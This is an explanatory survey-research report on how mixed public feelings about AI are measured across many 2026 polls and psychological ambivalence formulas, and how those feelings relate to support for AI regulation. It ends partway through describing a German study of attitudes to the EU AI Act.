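# How mixed public feelings about AI turn into political demand for regulation

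## What it means to be of two minds about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which normally takes human intelligence, such as writing, translating, programming or spotting a tumour on a scan. Since ChatGPT brought it to a mass public at the end of 2022, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about it, and a large share report both positive and negative feelings. A woman may expect AI to find the drug that saves her father and also to take her son's job. Legislatures are debating what AI companies should have to do before they release a new system. How her mixed feelings bear on that debate depends on what kind of mixed feelings they are, and on whether she does anything about them beyond answering a questionnaire.

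### Ambivalence, indifference and uncertainty

Ambivalence means holding strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing at once. A nurse offered a much better job in a city far from her parents is ambivalent if she badly wants both to go and to stay. Indifference means holding only weak views in either direction, as she might about whether her hospital paints its corridors cream or grey. Uncertainty means not knowing enough to judge, as with a new head of department she has never met.

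She could tick the middle box on a questionnaire in all three cases, whether she is uncertain, ambivalent or indifferent. A few weeks of working under the new head will end her uncertainty, but more facts about the job offer probably won't end her ambivalence, because a higher salary would strengthen one side and a sicker parent the other. In politics, good information can settle an uncertain voter, while an indifferent one will barely notice that a law has passed. An ambivalent voter cares a good deal and has reasons both to welcome a rule and to resent it.

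### From opinion to political demand

Political demand is support for a specific measure, held strongly enough to affect votes, campaigns or lawmakers. It has four parts. A person wants rules in general. She backs a specific measure, such as a law requiring companies to submit new AI systems to outside testers. She ranks that measure high among the things she wants from government. And she acts on it by voting for or against a candidate because of it, writing to her legislator or giving money.

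Many people want rules for AI in general but don't support specific measures once they see the trade-offs. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, notes in *AI Governance* that almost everybody agrees child safety matters, but that this agreement is little help to anyone drafting a law. Fathom's pollsters found 47 percent of Americans in favour of international cooperation on AI, but only 34 percent when cooperation meant that the US would cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

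A person can fully support a measure and still care more about her rent. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but only about a fifth put AI among their top five issues, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 39 percent of American adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent prefer the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Even someone motivated to act has no obvious way to vote for AI rules if she sees no difference between the candidates.

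Ambivalence about AI probably matters most when people move from supporting regulation in general to judging a specific rule. Someone with mixed feelings can comfortably support "rules" because they sound like a way to keep AI's benefits and prevent its harms. A particular rule may be harder to support because it could also take away some of the benefits.

### How common mixed feelings are

The widest measurement comes from the AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos that covered 32 countries in 2026. On average, 51 percent of people said products and services using AI make them excited, and 50 percent said such products make them nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). People could say yes to both, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that many did.

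The averages alone don't prove that many people hold both feelings. They are 51 and 50 percent, which add up to 101, so the overlap could be as small as one person in a hundred. Showing a larger one would take individual answers, which Ipsos has. The regional figures in the full report, Ipsos (2026), are more informative. In Asia-Pacific, 64 percent were excited and 52 percent nervous, so at least 16 percent were both. In Latin America, 56 percent were excited and 47 percent nervous. Nervousness led excitement by 50 to 39 in Europe and by 65 to 29 in North America. Britain looks more like North America than like Europe, with 62 percent nervous and 29 percent excited, and excitement there fell eight points in a year. The overlap is therefore surest in the region with the most enthusiasm, and a public can be very nervous about AI without being especially ambivalent about it.

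Six American polls from 2026 give a sense of how much the answer depends on the question and on who asks it. Navigator Research is a left-leaning polling project that also publishes guidance on political messages. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, according to its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, and the public affairs firm Forbes Tate Partners ran its online survey of 2,036 people. For the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 citizens, and the results appear in the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The other three polls are from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026); Gallup and Bentley University, in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); and ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,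 oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll and fieldwork in 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Both or equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, in Axios, January 29 to February 4 | Own feeling: excited or concerned | 40% | 23% | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17 to March 20 | Impact on the US over ten years | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| Gallup, May 4 to 11 | More good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% |
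| Pew Research Center, June 22 to 28 | Own feeling about AI in daily life: excited or concerned | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Navigator Research, early October | Own feeling: hopeful or anxious | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| ABC News, October 9 to 13 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | No such answer |

Some of the spread in these results depends on whether people were thinking of themselves or the country. Annenberg asked for a forecast about the whole country, and a person who enjoys using AI at work can still be pessimistic about its effect on the country. In the ABC News poll, 50 percent said that AI was good for them personally, while 42 percent said it was good for society. Wording also matters. "Hopeful" is a weaker word than "excited", and three times as many Americans chose it in Navigator's poll as chose "excited" in Pew's.

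Whether a poll offers a middle answer matters even more. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. ABC News, the Post and Ipsos offered no such option, and 42 percent gave a positive answer, compared with 9 percent in Gallup's poll. The two questions aren't identical, so the comparison is rough. But if they were, 33 of Gallup's 52 points in the middle would have gone to "good" and only 18 to "bad" when people had to choose, so the people in the middle do not look like pessimists who are reluctant to say so.

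Fathom found more than four times as many excited people as Pew, probably because its respondents used AI more. Wording and the middle answer don't explain the gap, since both polls asked about excitement and concern, allowed for people who felt the two together, and found almost the same share of them. Fathom's mission to build a ["governance architecture"](#) for AI might tempt it to find worry, but hardly excitement. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents used AI at least weekly, while in Annenberg's survey of the same season 38 percent had used it "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. Frequent users are more hopeful. In Navigator's poll they split 40 to 26 in favour of hope, close to Fathom's figures for the whole country, while people who used AI rarely or never split 58 to 11 for anxiety.

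Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five American surveys that drew their respondents at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. He left out polls of opt-in panels, which anybody can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent on Pew's randomly recruited panel. Axios describes the Fathom poll as an online survey and does not mention random sampling, so it deserves the least trust on the balance of hope and fear.

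People in the middle may be ambivalent or only unsure, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps separate the two because the survey offered "not sure" as its own answer. In February and March, 23 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month were "not sure" of its impact on the country, against 8 percent of light users and 5 percent of heavy users. The share who expected equal good and harm rose with use, from 20 percent to 31 to 38. When Annenberg asked again in June and July, "not sure" still fell with use, and "equal" was again much less common among non-users (22 percent) than among light or heavy users (39 and 37). This is roughly what one would expect if familiarity with AI reduces uncertainty but not ambivalence. It isn't proof, because people who take up AI differ from people who don't even before they start using it.

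Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on thirteen areas of life, and people's hopes and fears were mostly about different areas. Medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 percent to 16. On jobs, 12 percent were positive and 58 percent negative, and on personal privacy, 6 percent were positive and 69 percent negative. A person can think, without contradiction, that AI will be very good for cancer research and very bad for her privacy.

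A respondent who ticks "equal" may feel strongly both ways, which is ambivalence, or feel little either way, which is indifference. Pollsters can better distinguish the two by asking about the good and the bad in separate questions. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 35 percent of Americans were excited about AI and 80 percent were concerned, so at least 15 percent were both. Only 6 percent were "very" excited, so no more than 6 percent can have been both very excited and very concerned.

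A University of Wisconsin team found the same contrast on a larger scale. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. About 86 percent rated AI at least somewhat risky for society and 75 percent rated it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least six in ten saw both risk and benefit. The shares drop to 49 and 26 percent if only the top two points of each five-point scale are counted, and those two groups need not overlap at all. Most Americans are therefore at least mildly of two minds about AI, but finding out how many feel both sides strongly takes a better measure than a middle response option.

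### Pace and danger in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the argument over regulation had turned to whether AI development should slow down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of the AI companies themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump opposed one for fear of losing ground to China.

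The poll behind that story came from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 randomly recruited adults between September 24 and 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI.

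Two days after those interviews ended, the Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73 percent of Americans were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks is unlikely. When ABC News and its partners asked two weeks later how great the risk of human extinction was, 33 percent called it high. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

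When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI development, 47 percent said American companies should slow down, and another 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The second option would be a moratorium, a halt for a set time or until a condition is met, not a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in mid-September, had found the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

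Even in this mood, people had not given up on AI's benefits. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Given those shares, at least about three in ten must have rated both goals that highly.

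## How ambivalence is measured

The published percentages give only a minimum estimate of how many people are ambivalent about AI. To count the people who have strong hopes and strong fears at once, a pollster has to ask each person about both and combine the answers. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how to combine them.

### Why one scale hides ambivalence

Most attitude questions use a single scale from "bad" to "good", with "neutral" in the middle. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, trace this design to the 1920s and illustrate its limitation with Hamlet, who both longs for death and dreads it but would score as roughly neutral.

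People who rate something on a single scale seem to answer by roughly subtracting their bad feelings from their good ones. In *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence* (Riketta, 2000), 100 German students rated an imaginary person from "likeable" to "disagreeable", then rated separately how positive and how negative they felt. The gap between the two separate ratings correlated with the single rating at .82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A single scale is therefore a good measure of which way people lean, but it doesn't show how strong their feelings are. Someone who rates both feelings at six ends up at zero, and so does someone who rates both at one.

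Suppose four people rate their hope about AI and their fear of it on separate scales from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The table shows each person's two ratings, the difference between those ratings, and the person's scores on three formulas for ambivalence.

| Respondent | Hope | Fear | Hope minus fear | Kaplan | Griffin | Gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
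| B | 1 | 6 | −5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 7.3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

Suppose four people have different feelings about AI. A has strong hopes and strong fears, B is mainly afraid, C has moderate hopes and fears, and D feels almost nothing either way. If a poll offers the answer "equally hopeful and anxious", C and D will both choose it, although C is ambivalent and D is indifferent. A is the most ambivalent of the four, but she leans slightly towards hope and may well choose "more hopeful". The middle answer can therefore include people who don't care and leave out people who are torn.

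### Three formulas

The Kaplan formula, from 1972, adds the positive rating P and the negative rating N, then subtracts the gap between them: P + N − |P − N|. For A, that is 6 + 5 − 1 = 10. The result is always twice the weaker rating, so anyone who uses the formula assumes that only the weaker feeling matters. A person with a hope of 7 and a fear of 3 scores 6, the same as a person with 3 and 3. B and D both score 2 because the weaker rating is 1 in each case, so Kaplan scores alone can't distinguish a frightened person from an indifferent one.

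Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published the Griffin formula in 1995. It averages the positive and negative ratings, P and N, to measure how strong the feelings are, then subtracts the gap between them to account for how unequal they are: (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. On 1 to 7 scales, scores run from −2, for someone who feels very strongly one way and not at all the other, to 7, for someone who feels very strongly both ways. The formula is based on the assumption that conflict grows as the two feelings get stronger and closer in strength. If S is the stronger rating and W the weaker one, it simplifies to (3W − S)/2, so an extra point on the weaker side raises the score three times as much as an extra point on the stronger side lowers it.

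Griffin scores separate B (−1.5) from D (1), but someone with a hope of 7 and a fear of 3 scores the same as D, who feels next to nothing. A low positive score can therefore come from mild conflict or from indifference, and only the two ratings themselves show which.

Priester and Petty built the gradual threshold formula from data on how conflicted people say they feel. In their first experiment, 323 students rated their positive and negative reactions to topics such as legal abortion, higher tuition fees and their own mothers, each from 0 to 10. About half an hour before or after, the students rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about the same topics. When the weaker reaction was only 0 or 1, students with a strong dominant reaction felt less conflict. When the weaker reaction was 2 or more, the strength of the dominant one made no detectable difference. The same threshold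 appeared when Priester and Petty gave 151 other students lists of good and bad traits of invented people. Because the researchers chose the mix of traits, this was good evidence that the mix causes the feeling of conflict.

Their formula is 5W^0.4 − S^(1/W). (They added 1 to every rating because their scales began at 0. Ratings that begin at 1 need no adjustment.) The power of 0.4 makes each extra point on the weaker side count for less than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 1.6 to the first term, while going from 6 to 7 adds only about 0.65. The exponent 1/W reduces the effect of the stronger rating as the weaker one grows. B's fear of 6 takes 6 points off her score because her weaker rating is 1, while A's hope of 6 takes off only 1.4 because her weaker rating is 5.

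D, who is indifferent, scores 4.0 on the gradual threshold formula, about halfway between the lowest possible score (−2) and the highest (9.6). The score is this high because Priester and Petty wanted to predict how much conflict people report, and their students reported more conflict about things on which they had few reactions than about things on which they had many reactions of one kind. Priester and Petty suggest that people with few reactions feel less certain, or suspect that there is another side they haven't heard about. Many people know little about AI, so a pollster who used this formula in a survey about it would count some uncertainty as ambivalence.

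In practice, the formulas rank people in much the same order. Riketta tested six of them by giving each student four traits of an imaginary person, of which between zero and four were bad. On all six, ambivalence was highest for students who had read two good traits and two bad ones. Griffin scores correlated most closely with the students' own reports of mixed feelings, at .62, compared with .57 for Kaplan and .54 for the gradual threshold. Kaplan scores, however, responded slightly more to the mix of traits. These differences are small for a sample of 100, and the best reason to prefer Griffin for measuring ambivalence about AI is that it separates people like B from people like D.

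### Potential and felt ambivalence

All these scores measure potential ambivalence, the conflict that a researcher computes from separate positive and negative ratings. Felt ambivalence is the conflict that people report when asked how torn they feel. Across Priester and Petty's experiments, the correlations between these scores and felt ambivalence ranged from .36 to .52, so the scores accounted for at most 27 percent of the variation in how torn people felt.

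Other studies have found an even weaker connection. Ng, See and Wallace (2022), in *When Objective Ambivalence Predicts Subjective Ambivalence*, asked 136 students in Singapore about yearly flu vaccination and found a correlation of .09 between potential and felt ambivalence, which is indistinguishable from zero. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, since they asked whether students found vaccination "delightful" or "disgusting", words few people would use for a flu jab. The connection also depended on what the students had just read. Those with more potential ambivalence felt more conflict after a factual message about the vaccine's benefits, but not after a message full of emotional words.

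Ng and colleagues attribute this to how easily conflicting reactions come to mind, and earlier studies they cite are consistent with that explanation. Potential ambivalence turns into felt ambivalence more often when people think about both sides at once or have to choose between two options. This probably matters a lot for AI, because people's hopes are mostly about medicine and their fears mostly about jobs and privacy. Someone can read about a new drug on Monday and layoffs on Thursday without feeling torn, but is more likely to feel torn when a candidate asks them to back a law that would affect both.

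Political scientists have found the same gap between the ambivalence people report and the ambivalence calculated from their ratings. *Ambivalence about Social Welfare* (Gainous, 2008) reports a telephone survey of 607 registered voters in Florida. Respondents gave separate positive and negative ratings, from 1 to 4, to seven government goals, such as helping homeless people find housing. They were also asked whether government should provide more services or spend less. Half were offered the answer "torn between the two" to this question, and 24 percent of them chose it. The other half were not offered it, but 13 percent of them volunteered a mixed answer. Neither answer correlated meaningfully with Griffin scores computed from the separate ratings (.06 and −.08).

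Gainous concludes that separate ratings work better. He argues that asking people whether they feel torn is like asking patients to diagnose themselves instead of asking for their symptoms. He also found that conflict between a person's values predicted the separate ratings better than it predicted the other measures. But his comparison is inexact, because being torn between higher and lower spending is different from having both good and bad feelings about housing the homeless. Separate ratings also have problems. Nearly 7 percent of the sample gave both the most positive and the most negative rating possible to the idea that every child should have access to a good education, and it's hard to believe that they all understood the question.

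Felt ambivalence may be more useful than potential ambivalence for predicting behaviour. Ng and colleagues cite evidence that potential ambivalence affects what people do at least partly by making them feel conflicted. A pollster who wants to know whether a voter will act on her view of an AI law would therefore benefit from asking how torn she feels about it, as well as what she likes and dislikes.

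### Telling ambivalence from uncertainty

Equal ratings of hope and fear may come from someone who has thought hard about both, or from someone who is guessing. The political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm developed a way to tell the two apart by how predictable people's answers are, without asking about mixed feelings.

Measurement starts from the probit model, a standard statistical model that predicts the chance that a person says yes to a policy. It adds up the things that push her towards yes or no, such as her party, religion and values, into one score, then uses the bell curve to convert that score into a probability, P(yes) = Φ(score). A score of 1 gives a probability of 84 percent. In the ordinary model, everyone's answers scatter around their scores by the same amount. Alvarez and Brehm let the scatter differ from person to person, so that P(yes) = Φ(score/σ), where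 σ is the person's own spread. With a score of 1 and a spread of 2, the probability falls to 69 percent. The larger the spread, the closer the probability gets to 50 percent.

They then estimate what makes the spread larger or smaller, to separate the two explanations. If a person is uncertain, her answers should become more predictable as she learns more. If she is ambivalent, her answers should be less predictable the more her core values conflict, and more information won't make them more predictable, because she can't weigh those values on the same scale.

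Alvarez and Brehm applied this approach to abortion in 1995 and found ambivalence. Answers were harder to predict among people whose core values conflicted, as they might for a devout churchgoer who also believes strongly in women's rights. Their *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997) examined four policy choices in a 1991 survey, together with beliefs such as individualism, authoritarianism and stereotypes about Black people. "Modern racism", roughly the view that discrimination is over and that Black Americans demand too much, explained people's choices better than any rival belief. The remaining variation here came from uncertainty rather than conflicting values. In *Hard Choices, Easy Answers* (2002), they developed the approach into a general theory of why some opinions are much more volatile than others.

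The method faces two serious objections. Gainous tried a version of it on his Florida data and found that voters with more conflict between their values gave slightly more predictable answers, the opposite of what the method predicts. He also points out that a large spread can come from ignorance, or from having no opinion, as easily as from ambivalence. Alvarez and Brehm try to deal with this by taking people's knowledge into account, but the spread still supports inferences only about groups, not about which individuals are ambivalent.

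A speaker at a University of Washington seminar raised the other objection in *Attitude Instability Due to Ambivalence*. People who are neutral between two options also give unpredictable answers, so a test based on predictability can't separate them from people who are torn. Respondents C and D above would both seem to answer at random. The method can help separate ambivalence from uncertainty but not from indifference, while separate ratings do roughly the reverse. A survey meant to distinguish all three would need separate ratings and some measure of what people know.

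For AI, the Annenberg poll roughly covers the information half of the test. "Not sure" answers became less common with more AI use, but "equal" answers didn't. A full test would start from a specific proposal, such as a law requiring outside testing of new AI systems. The pollster would measure how strongly people hold the values that the law might bring into conflict, perhaps free enterprise and protection of the public, and would quiz them on what they know about AI. If support were hardest to predict among people who hold both values strongly, and no easier to predict among the best informed, the cause would probably be ambivalence. Lawmakers could then expect opinion on the law to stay unsettled however much the public learned about it.

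### A tenth of Americans, or a third?

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) found much less ambivalence about AI than the polls. The study examined whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving, using answers that 5,255 American adults gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. It put 10.6 percent in a group called "AI Ambivalent". In the American polls of 2026 that offered a middle answer, between 26 and 52 percent chose it.

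Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers. The analyst chooses a number of groups, and a computer searches for the group sizes and typical answers within each group that best reproduce the survey responses. Rafe and colleagues tried every number from one to seven. The fit improved with each added group, so the statistics alone didn't determine how many to use. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5 percent of the sample.

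| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most risks; 54% more concerned than excited |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about every risk; 73% more concerned than excited |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about most risks |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Concern widely spread but lowest overall; 44% more excited than concerned |

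The group labeled ambivalent was the least worried and most excited of the four. Depending on the risk, between 46 and 63 percent of its members were not at all or not too concerned, and it had the highest share who trust AI with important decisions. Rafe and colleagues chose the label because the members' answers were spread out and seemed to show "genuine uncertainty". But uncertainty is different from ambivalence, and spread-out answers within a group need not mean that any one member has mixed feelings, since some members may be quite calm and others fairly worried.

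Most of the problem comes from the survey questions. Six of the nine questions analyzed asked how concerned people were about a particular risk: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. The other three asked about trust in AI, regulation, and whether people were more excited or more concerned. No question asked people to rate the benefits. Of the four imaginary respondents, A and B would both be classed as worried because they rate their fears 5 and 6, and A's hope rating of 6 would hardly show in the results.

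About 46 percent of Concerned Pragmatists and 27 percent of the Extreme Alarm group did not say they were more concerned than excited. By a rough calculation from the published figures, these people make up about 28 percent of all adults. They were very worried about specific risks but at least as excited as concerned overall, and they probably include the people most likely to be of two minds about AI. They outnumber the group labeled ambivalent by nearly three to one. A campaigner who relied on that label would aim her messages at the tenth of the public with the fewest worries.

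More people are classified as ambivalent when researchers ask about both the risks and the benefits of AI. Rafe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bao and colleagues, who applied the same method to 2,700 American adults but had them rate both. They classified 28.5 percent as ambivalent, 24 percent as "tepid" and only 6.6 percent as indifferent. They collected their data in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence about today's public. But it suggests that the ambivalent share in the Pew data is low mainly because the questions about benefits are missing.

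Polls on AI could reveal much more about ambivalence with a few changes. Some pollsters, including the University of Wisconsin team, already ask about the good and the bad separately, and anyone with the individual answers could compute a Griffin score of ambivalence for each person. The big American polls on hope and fear don't report how torn people feel, and few of them combine questions about feelings with a test of what people know.

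These polls measure feelings about AI but not about the rules for it, which is perhaps their most important gap for lawmakers. Gainous asked Florida voters what they liked and disliked about particular government policies, and a pollster could do the same with a proposal to license AI companies or make them liable for harm. A person can have mixed feelings about AI but not about regulating it, or the reverse. For example, a woman may be deeply torn about AI but have no doubt that it should be tested before her hospital uses it.

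## Why hopeful people also want rules

Most people who are keen on AI still want more regulation of it. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 57 percent of people who love the technology wanted more, as did 62 percent of frequent users. Among all Americans, 66 percent wanted more, up six points from December 2025, and only 12 percent wanted less.

Other polls found much the same. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California report a survey of 2,980 adults from the same month. Of those surveyed, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 73 percent among daily users, 76 percent among people who never use AI, and highest, at 84 percent, among those who use it less than once a month. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center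 had found 63 percent among heavy users and 71 percent among non-users.

Not all heavy users are enthusiastic about AI, which explains part of the puzzle. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July survey of 5,154 adults in which 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. This doesn't explain the 57 percent who love AI and want more rules for it. Hope and fear may affect different decisions. People may want rules so that they can use AI with less worry. They may only want more regulation than the little there is now, and telling a pollster so requires no sacrifice.

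Enthusiasts may also want different rules. In May, Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose annual gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adults overall trusted their member of Congress more than an AI company's chief executive on regulation, by 34 percent to 26. The 18 percent who used AI several times a day trusted the chief executive more, by 44 to 34 (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Some of these frequent users may want rules that the industry would favor.

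### Hope affects use, and fear affects views on rules

Hope may mainly affect whether people want to use AI, and fear whether they want someone to control it. If so, a person with a lot of both would use AI every day and vote for strict testing of it, and becoming more hopeful would not necessarily reduce their wish for rules.

The earliest good evidence for half of this comes from an online survey of 3,524 American adults in May 2021, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023). Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it, whether it needed careful management, and whether the government should regulate it. Each person answered for AI in general and then for three of six uses, such as medical diagnosis or predictive policing. Before answering about each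 use, they read one sentence describing a benefit and one describing a danger.

The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together. They assumed that people's background and values shape how much benefit they see in AI, and that all three shape their support for using and governing it. The values were individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk, and suspicion of new technology. People who saw more benefit were much keener on using AI, but perceived benefit had far less effect on whether they wanted AI managed or regulated. The full model accounted for 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation, compared with 19 percent without the links from perceived benefit to support and 8 percent without the links from values.

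People in analytical jobs, people in cities and people with higher incomes saw more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use, but they were also more likely to want it carefully managed and regulated. Older and more conservative people were warier of using AI and less willing to have the government regulate it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. On a five-point scale, the students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public, but their support for government regulation was almost identical.

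O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed the direction of each link, and they acknowledge that a model with different links could fit the same data. They collected their data before ChatGPT was released. They also didn't ask about fear of AI in particular, so the study is mainly evidence about hope.

In a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans, people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Perceived risk also predicted support for regulation in a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

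But Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI systems, or the companies that make them, were less inclined to support restrictions. Trust in AI isn't the same as hope for it, though the two are probably closely related. This finding most likely differs from the 2021 result because of the kind of rule involved. A ban or a slowdown would take away things that hopeful people look forward to, while "regulation by the government" need not. Hope may be unrelated to support for rules only when those rules preserve AI's benefits.

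Many people also separate the technology from the companies that sell it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71 percent of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest when developing data centres, and most daily AI users felt the same. They name this distrust as a key predictor of wanting regulation. A woman who relies on a chatbot to do her accounts can reasonably want an outsider to check what the company does with her financial information.

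### Rules as a licence to use AI

People may want rules for AI because they want to use it. Passengers board aircraft partly because they know inspectors have checked the planes, and few see the inspections as hostile to flying. People who accept a technology only if stated safeguards are in place give it conditional political support.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). In 2023, people chose from a list of things that might make them more comfortable, as the institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* explains. The 62 percent picked laws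 that would prohibit some uses and guide all the others, and 59 percent picked a clear procedure for appealing to a human against an AI's decision.

The institute's Nuala Polo argues in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* that people who don't trust government policy to protect them are less likely to adopt new technologies. If she is right, governments that want people to use AI should regulate it.

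People have taken up AI quickly, even though many are not willing to trust it. A University of Melbourne team and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Sixty-six percent used AI with some regularity, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. So at least a fifth of people used AI without being willing to trust it. In the United States, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in the summer of 2026, as Rutgers reports, although most Americans thought the government was doing too little.

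Polo's argument fits better where people have no choice about AI. People can close a chatbot they don't trust, but they can't stop an employer from using AI to sort job applications. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. More were open to AI in a supporting role, and 34 percent would let it assist with hiring. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. People may therefore accept more uses of AI if the law gives them some say over how others use it on them.

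All of this evidence relies on people's predictions about themselves. Someone who says a law would make her more comfortable may not notice when one passes, or may keep using AI as before. The British surveys show that people find the idea of rules reassuring, but they don't show that rules change what people do.

### More regulation than what?

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room reaches it. Wlezien argued that people who say they want "more" or "less" of a policy respond in a similar way, to the gap between what they want and what they have. He found that Americans' support for more defence spending weakened after spending rose. In symbols,

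R = P* − P

where R is the relative preference that people give a pollster, P* is the level of policy they want and P is the level they have now.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 1. An enthusiast who wants a 4 and her worried neighbour who wants an 8 will both ask for more regulation. If a new law raises the level to 5, the enthusiast will want less regulation and her neighbour will still want more, though neither has changed her mind about the right level. The model predicts that the majority for "more regulation" will shrink once a substantial law passes, and that hopeful people will leave it first.

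In the model, the majority can also grow without any new law. If AI becomes more powerful and the rules stay the same, people may want stricter rules than before, so P* rises while P does not. That could explain the six-point rise in Navigator's figures, but so could greater fear.

Respondents to the Annenberg surveys could say that the government had done "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much". In June and July, 29 percent of heavy users chose "about the right amount", against 15 percent of non-users, which fits the idea that heavy users want somewhat lighter rules. But non-users were also more likely to choose "too much" (13 percent against 6), which is harder to explain if non-users want the strictest rules. Overall, 65 percent answered "too little" in the spring and 68 percent in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

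Germany offers a better test because people there were asked to judge a specific set of rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others, was still a proposal at the time. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

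Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between survey answers. Each answer depends directly only on the answers whose arrows point to it, so the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of each answer's probability given those that point to it. The researchers used a computer to search for the arrows that best fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. They ruled out implausible arrows, such as one from a person's opinions to her age. They ran the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results into one network.

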